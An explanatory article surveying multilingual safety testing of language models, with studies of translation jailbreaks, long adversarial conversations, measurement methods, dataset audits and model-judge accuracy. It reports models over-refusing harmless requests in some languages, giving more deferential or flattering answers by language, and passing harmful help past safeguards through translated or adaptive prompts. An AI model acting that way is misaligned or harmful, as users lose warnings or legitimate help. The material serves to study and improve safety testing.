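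The biggest prediction errors in the mathematics study also came from oddities of particular models. One model scored 23% in English, when 75% was expected from its size and the features of the language. Safety results can be just as hard to predict, even between similar languages. Czech and Slovak speakers can usually understand each other, and both languages use the Latin alphabet. Yet after English-only training, Krasnodębska and colleagues' larger model failed on 3.2% of harmful requests in Czech and 13.5% in Slovak. A developer that tested only Czech and assumed the same rate for Slovak would have estimated about a quarter of the true rate. After training in all 12 languages, the rates were 0.5% and 0.7%, so inferring one language's rate from another's may be safer when the safety training included both.

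Developers also can't use ability scores in place of safety tests. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten leading models in ten languages and found that higher scores on general knowledge went with fewer safety failures, with a correlation of −0.47. But that was because some models and some languages do better overall. After the researchers removed the averages for each model and language, the correlation was −0.03. So if a model is unusually good at Hindi for its overall level, that is almost no evidence that it is unusually safe in Hindi. The test varied the country along with the language, which could hide a connection, but on this evidence Anthropic's table of ability scores can't replace safety results in the nine languages that the company's main safety test left out.

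A language's resource level doesn't reliably predict how safe a model will be in it, either. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The training experiments and studies of model internals described here used open-weight models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Safety training may carry over differently in the largest current models, but outsiders can't check this without access to the models' parameters.

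Developers do have that access, and could make better predictions than anyone else. They could look at the internal pathways involved in refusals as well as the similarity between languages that Li and colleagues measured. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that models were safer in languages that shared more of these pathways with high-resource languages. To show that such predictions work, a developer could predict the failure rates for ten languages, then test those languages and publish both sets of numbers.

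Until somebody does this for a current model, testing a sample of languages is a good way to decide where to test next, but it is a poor basis for claiming that an untested language is safe. The sample also has to include the kinds of language it is supposed to represent, and none of the seven languages in Anthropic's test of Claude Fable 5.1 is low-resource.

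## How models behave when tested in many languages

Outside researchers have been sending harmful requests to released models in low-resource languages since 2023. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into such languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), translation raised the share of requests that got past the model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, counting a request as successful if it worked in any of several languages. Also in 2023, Deng and colleagues published MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in ten languages. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave harmful answers to about 83% of them in Swahili.

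### Single requests and longer conversations

Newer models do much better on translated requests sent as a single message. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. They used Google Translate to translate the MultiJail requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and kept 47 whose translations had good automatic quality scores. DeepSeek-V3 was the only model to give harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

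Every model had its lowest rate in English, but these differences are uncertain. With 47 requests, one bad answer moves a rate by about two points, and the effect of language was not statistically significant for any single model. The fall from 83% may also be partly due to differences between the tests, because Deng and colleagues added hostile instructions to the requests in some of theirs.

Models did much worse in longer conversations. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations from a collection in which people had talked models into harmful answers in English, and translated the user's messages. In Swahili, the share that ended in a harmful answer ranged from 41.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 70.9% for DeepSeek-V3. In English it was higher, from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini. So these models were weak in long conversations generally, and low-resource languages didn't make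 them weaker. But the choice of conversations raises the English figures, because each one had already drawn a harmful answer in English.

Native speakers then held similar conversations with three of the models. They corrected the machine translation and adapted what they wrote to the model's replies.

| Language | Harmful answers, fixed messages | Harmful answers, native speakers |
|---|---|---|
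| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Marx and Dunaiski's English figures cast doubt on their conclusion that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages. The rate rose by 15 points in English, where nothing needed translating, and by only 12 or 13 in isiXhosa and isiZulu. In any language, a person who can react to the model's answers is probably a more effective attacker than a fixed script. Bad translation does help explain why isiXhosa and isiZulu look safest in the table, because the models gave more nonsensical or unrelated answers in those languages and nonsensical answers are harmless.

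Other single-message tests also show a smaller gap than in 2023, with large differences between models. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests, but 35 (9.3%) to the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A guard model graded the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked those in Yoruba. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) covers six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 18% of requests in English and 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better in Yoruba than in English. The researchers caution that a lower rate of harmful answers indicates safety only if the model engaged with the request.

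The strongest models in these comparisons show no gap between English and other languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (July 2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 on 670 requests in English and on a full set of 2,680 in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got 1.00 on both. The other twelve scored 0.03 lower on average on the full set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell the most, from 0.65 to 0.53.

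That comparison understates the drop, because a quarter of the full set is English. For Gemini 2.5 Flash to average 0.53 over four languages with 0.65 in one of them, it must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three:

(4 × 0.53 − 0.65) ÷ 3 = 0.49

Even so, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of language. Mistral Large scored 0.20 in English, so its English users probably had much less protection than Gemini 2.5 Flash users in any of the four languages. Four languages are also too few to support many conclusions about Khmer or Hausa.

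### Models that fail more often in English

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test in May 2026. They sent all 315 MultiJail requests, in ten languages, to 16 closed models, each at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration received every request ten times in every language, which produced 1.9 million responses. Failure rates across all the languages ranged from 2.3% for one Claude configuration to 28.1% for one of xAI's Grok models.

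A failure rate on its own doesn't show why a model failed. The model may be unsafe in general, the request may be a hard one, the model may handle the language badly, or that particular request may cause trouble in that particular language. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which exam boards use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. A simplified version of their formula is:

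chance of a safe answer = σ(θ − β − γ − τ)

Here θ is how safe the model is in general, β is how hard the request is in English, and γ is how hard the language is across all requests. The term τ is the extra difficulty of this request in this language, beyond what θ, β and γ account for. As in the DPO formula, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The full version adds a weight for how sharply each request separates safer models from less safe ones, and an adjustment for each model in each language.

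Suppose a model with a θ of 2 gets a request with a β of 0.5. In English, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the chance of a safe answer is σ(1.5), or about 82%. If γ is 0.3 for Swahili, the chance falls to 77%. If the request also has a τ of 0.7 in Swahili, perhaps because the translation obscures what the person wants, it falls to 62%. A developer who sees only the 62% can't tell whether to work on the model's Swahili in general or to look into this one request.

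Zhang and colleagues found that some requests were harder than in English even after allowing for each language's general difficulty. These were most common in the two languages with the least text, making up 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The gaps tended to be largest for physical crimes such as theft and smaller for abstract subjects such as discrimination. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, although a few bad mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases.

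The models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often answering the same request safely on some tries and unsafely on others. A test that sends each request once will therefore be less reliable in Javanese than in English, even with the same number of requests.

The most surprising result is that 22 configurations failed more often in English than in low-resource languages. Averaged over all its configurations, Grok failed 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its best language. The team checked whether Grok only seemed safe because it hadn't understood the Bengali. Only 2.2% of the answers showed incomprehension, and after correcting for that, the failure rate in English was still 6 to 9 points higher than in each of the low-resource languages.

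Counting 22 configurations makes the pattern look more widespread than it is. Sixteen of them are four Grok models at four settings each. Another four are a single DeepSeek model, whose overall failure rate was about 3%, so its rates can't differ much between languages. The other two are Claude configurations. OpenAI's models mostly showed the older pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

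Still, the reversal also appeared on a second set of requests, XSafety, in 22 of 53 configurations, and this time eight of the 22 were OpenAI's. When *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, all four models tested were less safe in every other language than in English. Zhang and colleagues can't explain the change, but they suggest that companies may be aiming for different balances of helpfulness and safety, which would fit the pattern's variation by company.

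### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

Results look much worse in Migone (2026), *Global Security Blind Spots*, a study of ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone counted only requests that a model had answered safely in English, and measured how often the model answered the translation unsafely. The average rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

Migone has ties to Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data and would gain if developers decided they needed more of it. Welo Data (2025) announced a study with the same ten-model, 79-language design in November 2025, and Welo Data (2026) filed a press release about it under Migone's name at a conference in Doha. The firm's interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the work, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. The 2025 announcement suggests that the models date from 2025 or earlier. It reports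 210,000 model-request pairs, or about 266 requests for each model in each language.

The failures were concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same for all ten models. Migone warns that this shared pattern is confounded by bad translation, since the translated requests were garbled more often in some languages than in others. The models differed in how they followed the pattern, and those differences held up under every check in the study.

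Migone's other main result is that the ranking of models depends on how the comparison is limited to requests with safe English answers. Migone tried three of several reasonable methods on the same responses, and nine of the ten models changed places in the ranking, which should worry anyone who wants to use such figures to pick a model.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two models, Wren and Finch, get the same 100 requests. Wren answers all 100 safely in English and fails on 30 of them in Hausa. Finch fails on the 40 hardest requests in English. In Hausa it fails on the same 40 and on 12 of the remaining 60. If each model's Hausa failure rate counts only the requests it answered safely in English, Wren's is 30 out of 100, or 30%, and Finch's is 12 out of 60, or 20%. Finch looks safer, although it gave 52 unsafe answers in Hausa and Wren gave 30. Finch's rate leaves out the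 40 hardest requests because it failed on them in English, while Wren's rate includes them.

Now suppose the comparison covers only the 60 requests that both models answered safely in English, and that Wren fails on six of these in Hausa. Wren's failure rate is then 10% and Finch's is still 20%, so their order reverses even though no answers changed.

### Ten languages graded by people

The joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested fewer models and languages, but people graded the answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The full test had 699 requests per language, though participants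 translated only part of it for some languages. An answer counted as acceptable if it was safe and relevant.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. English scored slightly higher than most languages, and all ten scored within about 10 to 15 points of it. Mandarin Chinese and Japanese scored lower than English, so the gap was not limited to languages with little text.

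The type of harm made a large difference.

| Harm type | Requests in the full test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 251 | Weakest overall, above all outside English; about 50% acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model |
| Privacy | 148 | English about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 for the other |
| Violent and non-violent crime | 100 each | Between jailbreaks and intellectual property in most languages |
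| Intellectual property | 100 | Strongest in most languages |

English answers did poorly on privacy, sometimes opening with a warning and then giving the information anyway. The graders saw the same pattern with other harms in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili.

More than a third of the requests in the full test are jailbreaks, which pulls the overall rates down. A model that gives acceptable answers to 50% of jailbreaks and 90% of all other requests would have an overall rate of about 76% on the full test, where 251 of the 699 requests are jailbreaks. With only 100 jailbreaks and the same other requests, its rate would be about 83%, so a developer could raise its published rate by seven points just by including fewer jailbreaks.

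The exercise came close to testing whether official support for a language goes with safer answers in it. One of the two models officially supports several of the ten languages, while the other officially supports only English. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on some harms. But Vij and colleagues anonymised the results, so readers can't tell whether the model that supports more languages was safer.

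Both models did reasonably well in Cantonese, although it was not on either model's list of supported languages. They failed only in Cantonese no more often than they failed only in English. This is a small counterexample to the idea that models are unsafe in unlisted languages. However, the Canadian team that ran the Cantonese tests covered privacy and intellectual property but not jailbreaks, the category with the worst results in other languages.

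Vij and colleagues rightly call their findings only indicative. They ran most of the tests once, with few graders per language, and both models are now old.

### Why the results seem to disagree

Welo Data writes on the page for its study, *Global Security Blind Spots*, that simple translation is often enough to get past a model's safeguards. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that simple translation is no longer enough, and Zhang and colleagues found models that were safer in Bengali than in English. These findings conflict mostly because the researchers counted different things.

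Migone's measure can't show a model doing better in another language than in English, because it leaves out every request that went wrong in English. Suppose a model gets 100 requests in both English and Bengali, with these results:

| | Safe in Bengali | Unsafe in Bengali | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unsafe in English | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The model failed on 20 requests in English and 15 in Bengali, so Zhang and colleagues would correctly count it among those that do worse in English. Migone would set aside the 20 requests that failed in English and report, also correctly, that translating the other 80 got past the model's safeguards in 8 cases, or 10%.

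Chance alone can also produce a high figure on Migone's measure. If a model gave unsafe answers to 20% of requests at random, whatever the language, then 20% of the requests it had answered safely in English would get an unsafe answer in Bengali. The same would happen if those requests were sent again in English. The rate for repeated English requests is therefore the natural baseline for a study like Migone's, and only the excess over it is the effect of translation.

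Which measure is better depends on the user. The 15% applies to a Bengali speaker who never writes to the model in English, and the 10% applies to someone who has been refused in English and tries the same request in one other language. If that person tries ten languages, the right measure is the share of requests that work in at least one of them. GPT-4's 79% was calculated this way, and such a figure will nearly always be higher than the rate in any single language.

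The choice of test languages also matters. Only three of the ten languages in MultiJail are low-resource: Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. All three have tens of millions of speakers, and many of Migone's 78 languages must have far less text online than they do. A model could be safer in Bengali than in English and still do badly in most of those languages.

Without Grok, the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found would involve six configurations. Grok also failed often in English, so it had more room to do better in other languages. A model that almost never fails in English can hardly do better in other languages, though it can do worse.

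The studies also score garbled and irrelevant answers differently. Marx and Dunaiski counted a garbled answer as not harmful, which made isiZulu look safer. In the joint exercise, an irrelevant answer didn't count as acceptable, and Farsi, Telugu and Swahili had more irrelevant answers than the other languages. A model that answered every isiZulu request with gibberish would get a perfect score by the first standard and a terrible one by the second. The second is the fairer test for a developer that claims to support isiZulu, because a model that produces gibberish in a language doesn't support it.

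### Refusing acceptable requests

Models can also refuse too much in some languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two small open-weight models in English and eleven other languages, using a test that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones worded to look unsafe. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 refused unsafe requests at about the same rate in every language, but it also refused 6.4% of the harmless requests in English and 13.0% to 23.7% in the other languages.

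Outside English, Llama complied with more harmful requests. Qwen refused innocent questions more often, at two to nearly four times its English rate in those eleven languages. Testing with only harmful requests would have revealed the problem in Llama but not the one in Qwen.

Some models refuse too much in every language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested eight open-weight models and found that attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, almost never succeeded. But GPT-OSS-20B also refused a large share of acceptable requests in every language, including English, and the paper attributes the model's good safety record to this over-refusal.

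Some safety tests, such as MultiJail, give models credit for refusing harmless requests. When Zhang and colleagues had a model review MultiJail's 315 requests, it rated 45 of them as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

Models refuse ordinary questions far less often than harmless requests that look dangerous. *HealMed* (2026) asked four closed models 400 medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused about 16 of the 3,600 (0.44%), and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili and Zulu, where its refusal rates were 1.50% and 2.00%. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two questions in total, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Over-refusal of plain medical questions in these languages seems close to solved, at least in the leading closed models. Anthropic's over-refusal rate of zero for Claude Fable 5.1, measured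 through the API in seven languages, is consistent with this. The poor results on harmless requests that look dangerous come from smaller and older models.

The quality of a correct refusal can vary by language. In the joint exercise, both models usually gave reasons or suggested legal alternatives in every language, but the Farsi graders found the supporting information better in English. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi also tended to be less direct. This may be politeness, since a flat no can be rude in those languages, but it could also make it harder for a person or a grading model to tell whether the model has refused.

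### Differences that refusal tests miss

A model can give a dangerous answer to a question it was right not to refuse. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises multilingual safety tests for checking only whether a model refuses, because this misses cases where the model goes along with a dangerous assumption. Suppose a man mentions that he has replaced his insulin with herbal tea and asks how long to steep it. The model has no reason to refuse, but a safe answer has to address his stopping insulin. If the model does that in English but gives only the steeping time in Amharic, a test that checks only for refusals will find no difference between the two languages.

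*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) scored how well models warned users about steps that could destroy their data. The average score was 0.728 in English and 0.690 in Bengali. GPT-5.4 scored highest in both languages, at 0.967 and 0.925, while DeepSeek 3.2 fell from 0.866 to 0.730. On the worst-affected subjects, which included recovering data from old discs and multi-drive storage systems, the Bengali answers more often left out a warning that the loss could be permanent. The average difference was small, but a user who doesn't get that warning could lose their files.

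A model's general manner also changes with the language. *Claude's values across models and languages*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, examined 309,815 conversations in which people asked Claude for something with no single right answer, such as advice on a job offer. The conversations were split evenly across three Claude models and the 20 most-used languages on claude.ai. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, Claude had expressed in each conversation. After allowing for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed, Anthropic reduced the values to four scales based on which ones tended to appear together.

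Claude's behaviour varied most between languages on a scale from warmth to rigour. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and praised people's ideas more often. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it was more likely to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence. On a second scale, Claude was most willing to admit its errors in Dutch and most inclined to give polished, confident answers in Indonesian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different ideas of how good it is.

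The scale most relevant to safety runs from deference (giving people what they want) to caution, which includes warning them about risks. Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. If that holds for risky decisions, an Arabic speaker planning to put all his savings into one company might hear less about the danger than an English speaker. But this scale varied less between languages than the warmth scale did, and Anthropic didn't measure whether anyone got worse advice.

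The four scales together account for only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, which is one reason not to make too much of the study. The Decoder, a technology news site, also points out that one of the three models studied, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assigned the labels, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias in them. If Sonnet labels ordinary politeness in Hindi as warmth, some of the apparent difference between languages could come from the labelling.

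Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes these differences or how many of them it should try to remove. People expect different manners in different languages, so some variation is probably good. Variation in the substance of an answer is harder to defend. If a business plan has a serious flaw, the person asking in Hindi needs to hear about it as much as the person asking in Russian, however kindly Claude puts it.

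The substance of a model's answers might also change with the language when the topic is political. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on deference to governments in local languages. Someone who asks about a banned protest in the language of the country where it happened could get an answer closer to the government's account than someone who asks in English. A harmless response rate would not show this difference, because the model would have answered both people and neither answer would help anyone commit a crime. To find it, a developer would have to ask the same political questions in several languages and have people who know the country compare the answers.

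## Can safety in a language be measured well enough to back a claim?

Suppose a developer reports that its model responds harmlessly 97% of the time in English and 95% of the time in Hausa. To get the Hausa figure, somebody had to write harmful requests, translate them, check the translations, collect the model's answers and grade them. A mistake at any of these steps could easily move that figure by more than two points in either direction.

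### How a multilingual safety test is built

The joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute is a good example because Vij and colleagues describe every step. They took the requests from three existing collections. Teams in the participating countries translated the requests into nine languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Human reviewers and a third model then graded the answers of the two models under test.

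A request can be a bad test item before anyone translates it. The Canadian team graded the Cantonese answers by the law and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped would have failed the test without doing any harm.

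Other test items measure ability rather than safety. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Madhava Gaikwad excluded 25 copyright requests from the results because Llama 3.1 reproduced song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Including them would have made the model look safer in Yoruba only because it writes the language badly.

Translation can change what a request asks for. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes a project called LinguaSafe, whose translation error rate was 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. The team cut these rates to 12% and 3% by having a model rewrite the translations and people refine them. Even 12% is high for a test that has to detect a failure rate of 2%. In another project, ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some of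 the rest. If a translator tones down harmful requests, the model being tested looks safer.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that translation explains much of what they found. They argue that if translated requests simply confused models, every other language should look less safe than English, yet 22 of their configurations were least safe in English. Their argument is persuasive for their own test, but people translated most of the test material, and machine translation into smaller languages may distort results more.

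Native speakers can catch many bad translations if they read enough of them. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in 12 South Asian languages, reviewers checked 720 translated requests and replaced 28, or about 4%. They replaced one of the 60 they checked in Gujarati and five of the 60 in Tamil.

A model may not answer in the language being tested. In the joint exercise, one model answered half of the Cantonese requests entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. The other model mostly used Mandarin or a mixture of Mandarin and Cantonese. The resulting safety rates describe what a Cantonese speaker would receive, but they are weak evidence of how safe the models are when they write Cantonese.

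The last step is grading, which most developers and researchers leave largely to a model judge. Some try to help the judge by giving it English text. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, the judge graded each answer against the original English request. The judge then doesn't need to understand the translated request, but if the translation changed the meaning, it grades the answer against a different request from the one the model received.

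### An audit of Hausa, Swahili and French

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using datasets that others have already built and checked. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (August 2026) audited the quality of 25 language slices (the parts of such datasets in a given language), seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. They compared the claims made for each slice with the methods section of the dataset's paper and with the released files.

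They looked for six kinds of gap between what a dataset's description promises and what a user of one language gets.

| Kind of gap | An example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Origin of the text | Descriptions of TukaBench imply that native speakers composed its African-language requests, but its makers wrote them in English and machine-translated them before native speakers edited them |
| Agreement between annotators | Only six of the 25 slices come with a figure for how far annotators agreed in that language |
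| Access | TukaBench's paper describes 986 Hausa items, but the public release has 300 |
| Harms covered | No dataset has any self-harm items in Hausa, translated or otherwise |
| Reuse | Four of the Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets |
| Measured quality | One project's Hausa policies fell below its own threshold for translation quality |

The last example, UbuntuGuard, is intended for guard models in ten African languages. UbuntuGuard had experts write questions in English, used models to turn these into safety policies and conversations, and machine-translated the results. It set a minimum score of 70 for translation quality. The Swahili policies scored 93.30 and the Hausa policies 66.37, but UbuntuGuard released both.

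Onuoha and colleagues treat this as their strongest evidence that quality can differ between languages within one dataset, because both languages went through the same process. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the problem seems to lie in translating long, formal policies rather than in the automatic score being unreliable in Hausa. Human checking was limited to one native speaker per language, who read 20 sampled pairs. Even if all 20 were fine, up to 14% of the rest could be bad.

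The audit's most worrying finding is that neither Hausa nor Swahili has any items on self-harm or sexual content that native speakers wrote in the language. Swahili has some that professionals translated and adapted, while Hausa has translated items on sexual content but none on self-harm. People often talk about suicide through idioms and euphemisms that differ between languages, so a developer that tests Hausa with a translated English sentence may miss how a Hausa speaker in distress would write.

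Models do much worse in longer conversations than on single requests. For the harms it covered, the audit found safety data on such conversations in Hausa and Swahili only in UbuntuGuard, and that data was generated by models and machine-translated.

A lack of text explains only some of this. Swahili and French each have native-written items in four of the audit's six harm categories, while Hausa has them in two. Swahili even has native data on political misinformation, collected around an election, which French lacks. Agreement between annotators was lowest in a Kenyan dataset of Swahili and mixed-language posts, at 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators were local fact-checkers, and they often couldn't agree on whether a post was derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. If they disagree that much, a model's score on those posts will depend heavily on whose labels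 the developer uses.

The audit acknowledges that it has the weakness it criticises in others. One person rated the severity of the gaps in each slice, and nobody measured how often a second person would have agreed. The audit also found its datasets by following citations, so it probably missed some. Findings such as the count of 300 released items are more reliable than the severity ratings because anyone can count the files.

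### Many languages but few safety tests

Two broader surveys suggest that the shortage extends well beyond these three languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues at Microsoft reviewed 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. They counted each dataset in each language as one entry and found that 56% of entries were translated from English, 36% were written in the language and 8% were partly adapted.

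Only about 25 entries tested safety, nearly all in high-resource languages. Even if each covered a different language, 194 of the 219 languages would have no safety test. The typical low-resource language had datasets for only one to three kinds of task, compared with 14 for the ten best-resourced languages. Datasets in low-resource languages were most often for translation or for classifying text by sentiment or topic.

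Twenty-five is too low an estimate for the whole field, since Onuoha and colleagues found about that many slices in just three languages. They searched specifically for safety material and included collections of hate speech and training data, while the Microsoft team surveyed benchmarks of every kind. In both counts, coverage gets thinner for languages with fewer resources.

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, 27 for safety and ten for ability. Nine of the ten ability benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. People therefore know how to build tests in these languages, but few have applied that knowledge to safety.

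Each benchmark was scored from 0 to 2 on nine features. Safety benchmarks did worst on dialects and language mixing, where the average was 0.44 and 18 of the 27 scored zero. Many people in India type Hindi and English in the same sentence, and a test in textbook Hindi doesn't cover that kind of writing. Only five benchmarks systematically measured over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

These scores are approximate. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks without seeing the original scores, the new scores matched the originals exactly only 51% of the time, but were within one point 92% of the time. The review is also not fully independent of the Hausa, Swahili and French audit, whose authors thank Mustafa for mentoring them.

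### How often model judges agree with people

A developer testing 50 languages will probably need a model to grade most of the answers. The joint exercise tested its model judge by having people grade the same answers.

| Language | Answers on which the judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less each |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
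| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

If most of the judge's errors in Japanese were in the same direction, they could hide or create a gap as large as any the exercise found between the overall rates for English and another language. Vij and colleagues avoided this by basing their published rates on the human grades.

A judge's errors are also hard to predict from a language's resource level. Japanese has far more text online than Swahili, but the judge did much worse in Japanese. Onuoha and colleagues note that Swahili was among the three languages where the judge and people differed most in a later joint exercise on AI agents that use software tools. A developer who has checked a judge on one kind of test in Swahili therefore can't assume it will be reliable on others.

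The judge's most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. It also missed unsafe details in answers that were otherwise fine. For example, a model asked about top-secret defence information refused in both English and Farsi, but in Farsi it went on to recommend sending such information through messaging apps such as Telegram, and the judge passed the answer. The judge was also too strict with Farsi refusals, which it often failed to recognise unless they came at the start, although polite Farsi tends to put the explanation first.

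Other teams have had better results. For *IndicSafeEval* (2026), two native speakers graded each answer in a sample as safe or unsafe. Their agreement with the judge, corrected for chance, was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi, which is very good. The task may also affect how well a judge does. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with people on 185 answers and found closer agreement on whether a model had refused than on whether it had given harmful help. A developer could probably trust an automated refusal rate more than an automated harm rate, though the refusal rate is less informative about safety.

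An LLM judge's safety verdict can also change when the same answer is translated. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated answers from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi and gave every version to six judges. On subjects such as violence and crime, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Command A each gave matching safety verdicts across languages about 95% of the time. Corrected for chance agreement, however, consistency was 0.80 for Gemini and 0.37 for Command A.

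The correction matters because a judge that labels nearly every answer safe will look consistent even if its labels have nothing to do with the answers. If it labelled 98% of answers safe at random, two of its verdicts on the same answer would match about 96% of the time. Some of the changed verdicts may have been correct, though, because the team translated the answers with Google Translate, and translation can change how safe an answer is.

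Researchers don't always run the checks that would reveal these problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge's output with human judgments or known correct answers, but sometimes in only some of the languages. One team built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English, where a check was least needed. Eight papers included no such comparison, and three of those involved low-resource languages. The review also cites a study in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, especially in lower-resource languages. If safety judges also score too high in this way, they will miss unsafe answers most often in lower-resource languages, where people are least likely to check.

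### How a weak judge can make a language look safer

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests in each of two languages. The judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe answers in both. It catches 95% of the unsafe answers in language A, but only 60% in language B. The rate it reports is:

reported rate = true rate × share caught + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Language A: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.4%

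Language B: 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 6.9%

The model is equally unsafe in A and B, but it appears to have a third fewer failures in B. The true failure rate in B could rise to almost 16% before its reported rate matched A's. A developer using these figures would probably spend its safety budget on A.

If the developer knows how often the judge errs, it can undo the distortion. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that simply rearranges the one above:

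true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share caught − false alarm rate)

For B, this gives (0.069 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01), which is 10%.

The hard part is measuring what share of unsafe answers the judge catches. People have to grade a sample that includes answers the judge passed, because some of those are unsafe answers it missed. If 10% of answers are unsafe, they would have to grade about 500 to find 50 unsafe ones. Suppose the judge caught 30 of those 50, or 60%. Its true catch rate could be from about 46% to 74%, so the corrected failure rate could be from about 8% to 13%.

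By then, the developer might as well use the human grades alone, since 500 human-graded answers with 50 failures give a rate of 10%, plus or minus 2.6 points, which is about as precise as the corrected figure. The correction is more useful if the developer can reuse the judge's error rates for its next model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new model's answers. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, which is likely to be a problem in many low-resource languages.

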